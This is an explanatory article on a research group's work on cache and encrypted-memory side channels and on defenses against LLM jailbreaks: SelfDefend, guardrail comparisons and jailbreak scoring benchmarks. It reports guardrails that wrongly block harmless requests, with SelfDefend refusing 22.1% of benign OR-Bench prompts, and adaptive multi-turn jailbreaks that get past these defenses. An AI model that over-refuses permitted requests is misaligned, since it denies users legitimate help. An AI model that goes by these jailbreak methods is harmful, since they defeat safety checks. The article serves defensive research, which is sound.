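| Implementation | Known points | New points | New and independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Libgcrypt 1.6.1, RSA | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Libgcrypt 1.6.1, ElGamal | 2 | 19 | 0 |
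| Libgcrypt 1.7.3, RSA and ElGamal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.7c, RSA | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2f, RSA | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.7c, AES | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2f, AES | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Botan 1.10.13, RSA | 0 | 29 | 2 |

The last column is a better measure of what was new, because many of the points use a value that the program fetched through an earlier leaking access, so they mostly reveal the same part of the secret again. Only four of the new points were independent of an earlier one. The two in OpenSSL came from the same code, which computes the key's length in bits. It looks up the key's leading part in a small table, and the lookup can reveal the first few bits.

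To check the results, the researchers ran the code on a simulated processor with pairs of secrets from the solver. They tested all eight independent points in RSA and ElGamal and eight of the 80 in AES. At every point tested, the code accessed different cache lines for the two secrets. In two of the seven implementations with leaks, however, both secrets produced a cache hit or both produced a miss, so the timing at that instruction would not have differed. CacheD assumes a strong attacker who can see which cache lines a program uses, and it reports weaknesses that someone might exploit, not working attacks.

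CacheD analyzes only the code that ran. For RSA and ElGamal, the team analyzed only the functions that do the exponentiation. A clean report therefore doesn't show that a program is safe. CRoCS MUNI, a cryptography research center at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, catalogs such tools and lists CacheD as unavailable and offering no guarantees.

### Covering more code and measuring the leak

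The next tool, CacheS, addressed the problem of coverage. In *Identifying Cache-Based Side Channels through Secret-Augmented Abstract Interpretation*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) argued that no existing approach was precise, thorough and fast enough at the same time. CacheS takes the compiled program itself as input, so it doesn't need a recording.

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program without running it, so it can consider paths that a single run would miss. It replaces exact values with descriptions that cover many possible values, such as "a number from 0 to 10", and merges the descriptions where two paths meet. But a vague description can make a harmless access look dangerous, and keeping exact formulas for everything takes too long on a large program.

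The "secret-augmented" version keeps detailed formulas for values that depend on the secret and only rough descriptions of the rest. It can then apply much the same test as CacheD, checking whether two secrets could lead the program to access different cache lines. The researchers reported previously unknown leaks to the developers of the cryptographic software, who confirmed that many were potential side channels.

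Both tools report only whether each instruction leaks, but a developer with hundreds of warnings also needs to know which ones matter. *CacheQL* (Yuan, Liu and Wang, 2022; published at USENIX Security 2023) estimates how much information each point leaks. It returns to analyzing recorded runs, estimating how well an observer could tell the records of different secrets apart. If the records look the same whatever the secret is, nothing leaks, and the leak grows as the records become easier to match with the right secrets.

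CacheQL then divides the total leakage among the instructions. Adding up their separate leaks would count the same information more than once, so CacheQL treats the instructions as players in a cooperative game, a mathematical model for sharing a joint payoff according to each player's contribution. For example, if two instructions each reveal the same four bits of a key and nothing else leaks, the total is four bits and a fair division assigns two to each.

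This approach can handle records with millions of entries and defenses that add randomness, such as blinding, which mixes random numbers into a calculation so that the same key leaves a different trace each time. CacheQL found a few hundred new leakage sites in OpenSSL 3.0.0, MbedTLS 3.0.0 and Libgcrypt 1.9.4. Many were in code that prepares data before the main cryptographic work. Yuan and colleagues point out that earlier tools had skipped this step because they could not analyze so much code. They also found places in Libjpeg, an image library, that leak information about the picture being processed.

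CacheQL goes back to using recorded runs, so, like CacheD, it cannot analyze code that the runs did not reach. Its measurements are also estimates that depend on a good sample of secrets.

### Leaks through encrypted memory

Libjpeg's leaks involve private data other than cryptographic keys, and the group has also looked for leaks of such data in hardware designed to protect it. Trusted execution environments protect data partly by encrypting a program's memory. A hospital could use one to run a neural network on patients' scans in a cloud that it did not fully trust.

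*CipherSteal*, the prize-winning 2025 paper by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, assumes a hostile cloud operator who controls the system software and can see encrypted memory but does not have the key. Some environments that encrypt memory do so deterministically, so the same value stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The operator can therefore tell when a stored value changes or returns to an earlier one without decrypting anything.

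Researchers had already used this side channel to recover cryptographic keys. Images are harder to recover because they contain far more information and the ciphertext reveals only part of it. Yuan and colleagues still reconstructed recognizable images that protected networks had processed. A companion paper from 2024, *HyperTheft*, used the same kind of leak to target a network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

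Defenses try to keep the host from using repeated ciphertexts to detect repeated values. Hardware can add fresh randomness each time it encrypts a value, or stop the host from reading the encrypted memory at all. Software can combine each value with a new random number before storing it, which works on existing machines but slows the program. A neural network writes to memory constantly, so masking every write this way would be slow, and developers would need to find out which writes depend on the input.

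## Defending language models against jailbreaks and measuring the defenses

Training an LLM to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak, so developers can add a guardrail, a separate mechanism that checks the LLM's inputs, internal state or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. Researchers usually score a guardrail by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that end in a harmful answer. They also need its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless requests it blocks, because a guardrail that blocked every request would have an ASR of 0 but be useless.

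In joint papers, Shuai Wang and his co-authors argue that a defense should also be fast, use few resources, and work on closed models, whose developers do not publish their internals. They want testers to measure resource use and false alarms as well as how many attacks a defense blocks. The biography on Wang's HKUST homepage contains no statement on wider risks from AI.

### A second model that checks the request

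SelfDefend, which the group presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is based on the shadow stack, a defense for ordinary software. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to in an area of memory called the stack. An attacker who makes the program write too much data there can overwrite the address and take control when the function ends. A shadow stack is a second, protected copy of the return addresses, and the program stops if the two copies differ.

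Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for LLMs in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024). They reasoned that every jailbreak must contain a harmful request, and that an LLM can often find it when told to look, even if the same LLM would otherwise have answered it. They checked this by hand on one example from each of three kinds of jailbreak.

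Xunguang Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) then built and tested the full system in *SELFDEFEND*. A research fund from the bank HSBC helped support the HKUST authors, and Juergen Rahmel of HSBC is a co-author.

SelfDefend sends each request to two models at once. The target model starts writing an answer, which the system holds back. The second model receives the same request with instructions to look for harm. If it finds none, it outputs "No" and the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part. Writing "No" takes far less time than writing an answer, so the check usually adds no delay.

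The analogy with a shadow stack is limited because a shadow stack only checks whether two numbers match, while the second model has to judge whether a request is harmful. It can therefore miss a harmful request or block a harmless one.

The team wanted the defense to stop every kind of jailbreak, add almost no delay for ordinary users, and protect both open and closed models. They also wanted it to explain its refusals, but did not consider this essential. In their survey of earlier defenses, most add-on checks made users wait, and most methods that changed the target model needed access to its internals.

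They wrote two prompts for the second model. The direct prompt tells it to copy out any part of the request that violates its safety policies. The intent prompt tells it to summarize in one sentence what the user really wants and then judge the summary. The intent prompt is meant for jailbreaks that do not state the harmful request openly. Wu and colleagues had earlier been wary of analyzing intent, because a long and mostly innocent request might hide a harmful part.

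### How well SelfDefend worked

The team first had the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check the requests they received. GPT-3.5 needed the intent prompt, which cut its average ASR over ten kinds of jailbreak from 0.655 to 0.236. GPT-4 did better with the direct prompt, which cut its ASR from 0.315 to 0.050.

But GPT-4 was expensive, and other companies might not want to send their users' requests to OpenAI. The team therefore trained a small open model, Llama-2-7b, to imitate GPT-4's judgments. They ran GPT-4 with both prompts on the opening messages of 38,961 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, in which people had tested AI assistants for harmful behavior. They then trained one copy of Llama-2-7b on GPT-4's replies to the direct prompt and another on its replies to the intent prompt. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves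 the model's original weights unchanged.

The table shows average ASRs calculated from the paper's figures for each kind of jailbreak.

| Model checking the request | Prompt | ASR, GPT-3.5 as target | ASR, GPT-4 as target |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 0.655 | 0.315 |
| Same model as the target | Direct | 0.598 | 0.050 |
| Same model as the target | Intent | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| Tuned Llama-2-7b | Direct | 0.154 | 0.113 |
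| Tuned Llama-2-7b | Intent | 0.128 | 0.089 |

Both tuned models protected GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 did when used as its own defense. Neither matched GPT-4 with the direct prompt, but both cost much less to run.

The checks added little delay. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked their own requests, over 95% of ordinary requests had no extra delay in three of the four configurations. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, about 80% had none. The tuned models added an average of 0.01 seconds or less to ordinary requests. For jailbreak attempts, the longest delay was 1.56 seconds with GPT-4 and 0.39 seconds with the tuned models.

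The team also compared SelfDefend with seven other defenses, using the ten kinds of jailbreak on six target models. SelfDefend had the lowest ASR in 55 of the 60 combinations, but the scoring favored it. A jailbreak counted against SelfDefend only if it got past both the second model and the target's own safety training. The team scored some rivals, including Meta's Llama Guard models, only on whether they detected the attack.

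Wang and colleagues also compared the checking models by themselves, which is fairer. On average, 18.39% of attacks got past the tuned intent model and 22.03% got past the direct one. Both still did better than Llama Guard 3, at 26.26%, but by a much narrower margin.

In the multilingual test, the target model, GPT-4, contributed much of the defense. The tuned intent model, whose training data was all in English, missed 56.5% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4 alone gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of them, and the two models together let through 4.4%.

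An attacker who knows about the second model can try to defeat both models. In tests of such attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, the average attack success rate was 0.193 with the direct version of SelfDefend and 0.023 with the intent version.

### Comparing guardrails

Wang and colleagues had argued that SelfDefend's design was preferable to a guardrail because it also uses the target's own safety training. In *SoK*, a later survey for IEEE S&P 2026, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) classed SelfDefend as a guardrail and tested it alongside eight others. Some had two versions, one that reads only the request ("Pre") and one that waits for the answer ("Post"), for a total of 13 entries.

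The survey measures three things:

- **Security** covers the ASR and the share of jailbreaks that the guardrail itself fails to flag.
- **Efficiency** covers the extra delay and the extra memory needed on the graphics processor.
- **Utility** is the FPR on ordinary questions and on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Each guardrail's composite score is the average of its five scores in the survey.

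| Guardrail | Average ASR | ASR, adaptive multi-turn attack | Jailbreaks not flagged | Composite score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.237 | 0.910 | – | – |
| PromptGuard | 0.163 | 0.910 | 0.597 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard (Post) | 0.225 | 0.960 | 0.225 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 0.150 | 0.940 | 0.361 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 0.160 | 0.970 | 0.425 | 0.64 |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 0.135 | 0.920 | 0.280 | 0.51 |

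SelfDefend's effectiveness varied widely between attacks. With the intent prompt, it cut the average ASR over eight of the nine attacks from 0.152 to 0.051. The ninth, an adaptive multi-turn attack, succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 91% without a guardrail. SelfDefend probably did not make the model less safe, since it can only add refusals. The attack creates new prompts for each system, and the difference is only three successes out of 100 harmful goals. But SelfDefend gave no protection against this attack, so it falls short of the team's aim of stopping every kind of jailbreak. The best guardrail against it, Gradient Cuff, still had an ASR of 0.640 and needs access to the target model's internals.

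The direct version of SelfDefend wrongly blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts, more than any other guardrail. In the original tests, the direct prompt lowered the share of normal requests that GPT-4 answered only from 97.3% to 94.6%. Those requests were everyday questions, which are much easier than the OR-Bench prompts to tell apart from harmful ones.

Checking the answer as well as the request reduces false alarms. WildGuard, another guardrail, blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked only the request and less than 5% when it also checked the answer. But checking the answer means waiting for the target model to finish writing.

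*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes SafeProbing, a defense that works while the target model is writing its answer. At intervals, it measures how likely the model is to label its own unfinished answer as illegal and unethical. The paper also reports tests for unnecessary refusals and loss of mathematical ability.

### Can one score rank the guardrails?

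To rank the guardrails, Wang and colleagues converted each measure to a scale on which the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (worst value − guardrail's value) / (worst value − best value).

The highest average ASR was 0.303 and the lowest was 0.135. SelfDefend (intent) had 0.150, so its score for ASR is (0.303 − 0.150) / (0.303 − 0.135) = 0.91. The composite is the plain average of this and the scores for unflagged jailbreaks, delay, memory and FPR:

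(0.91 + 0.73 + 0.97 + 0.73 + 0.61) / 5 = 0.79.

This put SelfDefend (intent) third, after PromptGuard and, by a very small margin, Llama Guard (Post).

An equal-weight average is a poor basis for a security decision, because low memory use can offset missed attacks. PromptGuard ranked first although it missed 59.7% of jailbreaks, and GuardReasoner (Pre) ranked last although it had the lowest ASR. Having no guardrail would score about 0.68 by the same average, ahead of seven of the 13 entries, because it adds no delay, memory use or false alarms.

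According to the survey, the best choice depends on the deployment. A company could decide the highest attack success rate (ASR) and false positive rate (FPR) it can accept, then choose the cheapest guardrail that meets both limits.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

An ASR also depends on how researchers decide that an answer is harmful. Most of the SelfDefend tests searched each answer for refusal phrases such as "I can't assist" and counted the attack as successful if there were none. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that this method was the most common and the most prone to error. An answer can contain no refusal and still be garbled or useless.

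Among failed jailbreaks in which the model only reworded the request, checking for refusal phrases counted 87.63% as successes, while Huang and colleagues' method counted 5.23%. SelfDefend's attack success rates are therefore less certain than they look, but this problem does not affect the number of requests the second model flagged.

GuidedBench, which the group presented at ICLR 2026, has 200 harmful questions, most of them rewritten from existing datasets. Each question comes with a list of specific things or steps that a useful answer would have to include, an average of 4.3 per question. Six specialists in LLM safety reviewed the lists. In software testing terms, each list is a manually written test oracle. An evaluator LLM only has to decide whether each listed point appears in the answer, not how harmful the answer is overall.

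The ASR then becomes a graded measure:

score for one answer = points met / points on its list

ASR = sum of all scores / number of questions.

An answer that meets one of four points scores 0.25. If the answer to a second question meets none, the ASR for the two is 12.5%.

Huang and colleagues report that this method reduced the variance between evaluator LLMs by at least 76.03%, and by about 82% compared with the overall scores of three rival systems. Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, so two experts labeled 700 answers by hand. The experts agreed with each other 93.43% of the time. One agreed with the evaluator used for the main results 97.14% of the time, and the other 94.86%.

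Researchers had claimed attack success rates above 90% for some jailbreak methods on earlier benchmarks, but the best of the ten methods that the team tested averaged 29.45%. That method needs access to a model's internals, so the team could test it only on two open Llama models. The best method without this requirement averaged 19.73% across five models.

Part of the drop comes from the new definition. A method that gets 30% of the points on every question has the same ASR as one that gets complete answers to 30% of the questions and nothing on the rest, though the second could be far more dangerous. All points also count equally, because the team decided that weighting them by risk would be too subjective.

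The target models in GuidedBench, SelfDefend and the guardrail survey all date from 2023 or 2024, so the reported attack success rates do not measure how often jailbreaks succeed against the models people use in late 2026.

### Function calls as a defense

The group's newer defense uses function calling, a feature that lets an LLM operate other software. A developer describes the available functions, such as one that looks up the weather, and the LLM outputs a structured call when it needs to use one. In this defense, the developer describes a function for each kind of forbidden request. If the LLM calls one of these, ordinary software can easily recognize the call and block the request. HKUST lists the full paper at ISSTA 2026, with Zhenlan Ji as first author and Rahmel again as a co-author.

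In *Digging Into the Internal*, a preprint by nearly the same team, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four open models from 2024. They wrote 12 rules on subjects such as fraud and malware, then gave each model the rules either as function descriptions or as ordinary instructions. Function calling improved the detection rate by an average of 135%. This gain is relative, so a model that caught 20 of 100 harmful requests with ordinary instructions would catch 47 after a 135% improvement.

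To find out why, the team skipped one layer of the model at a time and measured how far the output moved. For layer *l*, the average effect over a set of requests D is

effect of *l* = (1/|D|) × Σ ‖M(i) − M′(i)‖,

where M(i) is the model's output for request i and M′(i) is its output with the layer skipped. They also blanked out one clause of a request at a time to see which clauses mattered. They concluded that function calling changes how much each layer contributes and helps the model concentrate on the main point of a request.

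The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the method works. For each model, the team analyzed only requests that function calling had caught and ordinary instructions had missed, so the sample of 100 is not typical. The team also reported that function calling made each layer's effect more consistent across requests, but in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four models, the effect was less consistent than with ordinary instructions.

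Function calling also creates security problems, and the group has red-teamed coding agents to find weaknesses in how they use tools. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested other defenses for models that call functions and found none that worked in every situation. LLMs acting as guards either did not generalize well enough or had a high false positive rate. The paper suggests training specialized guard models, but the datasets for this do not yet exist.
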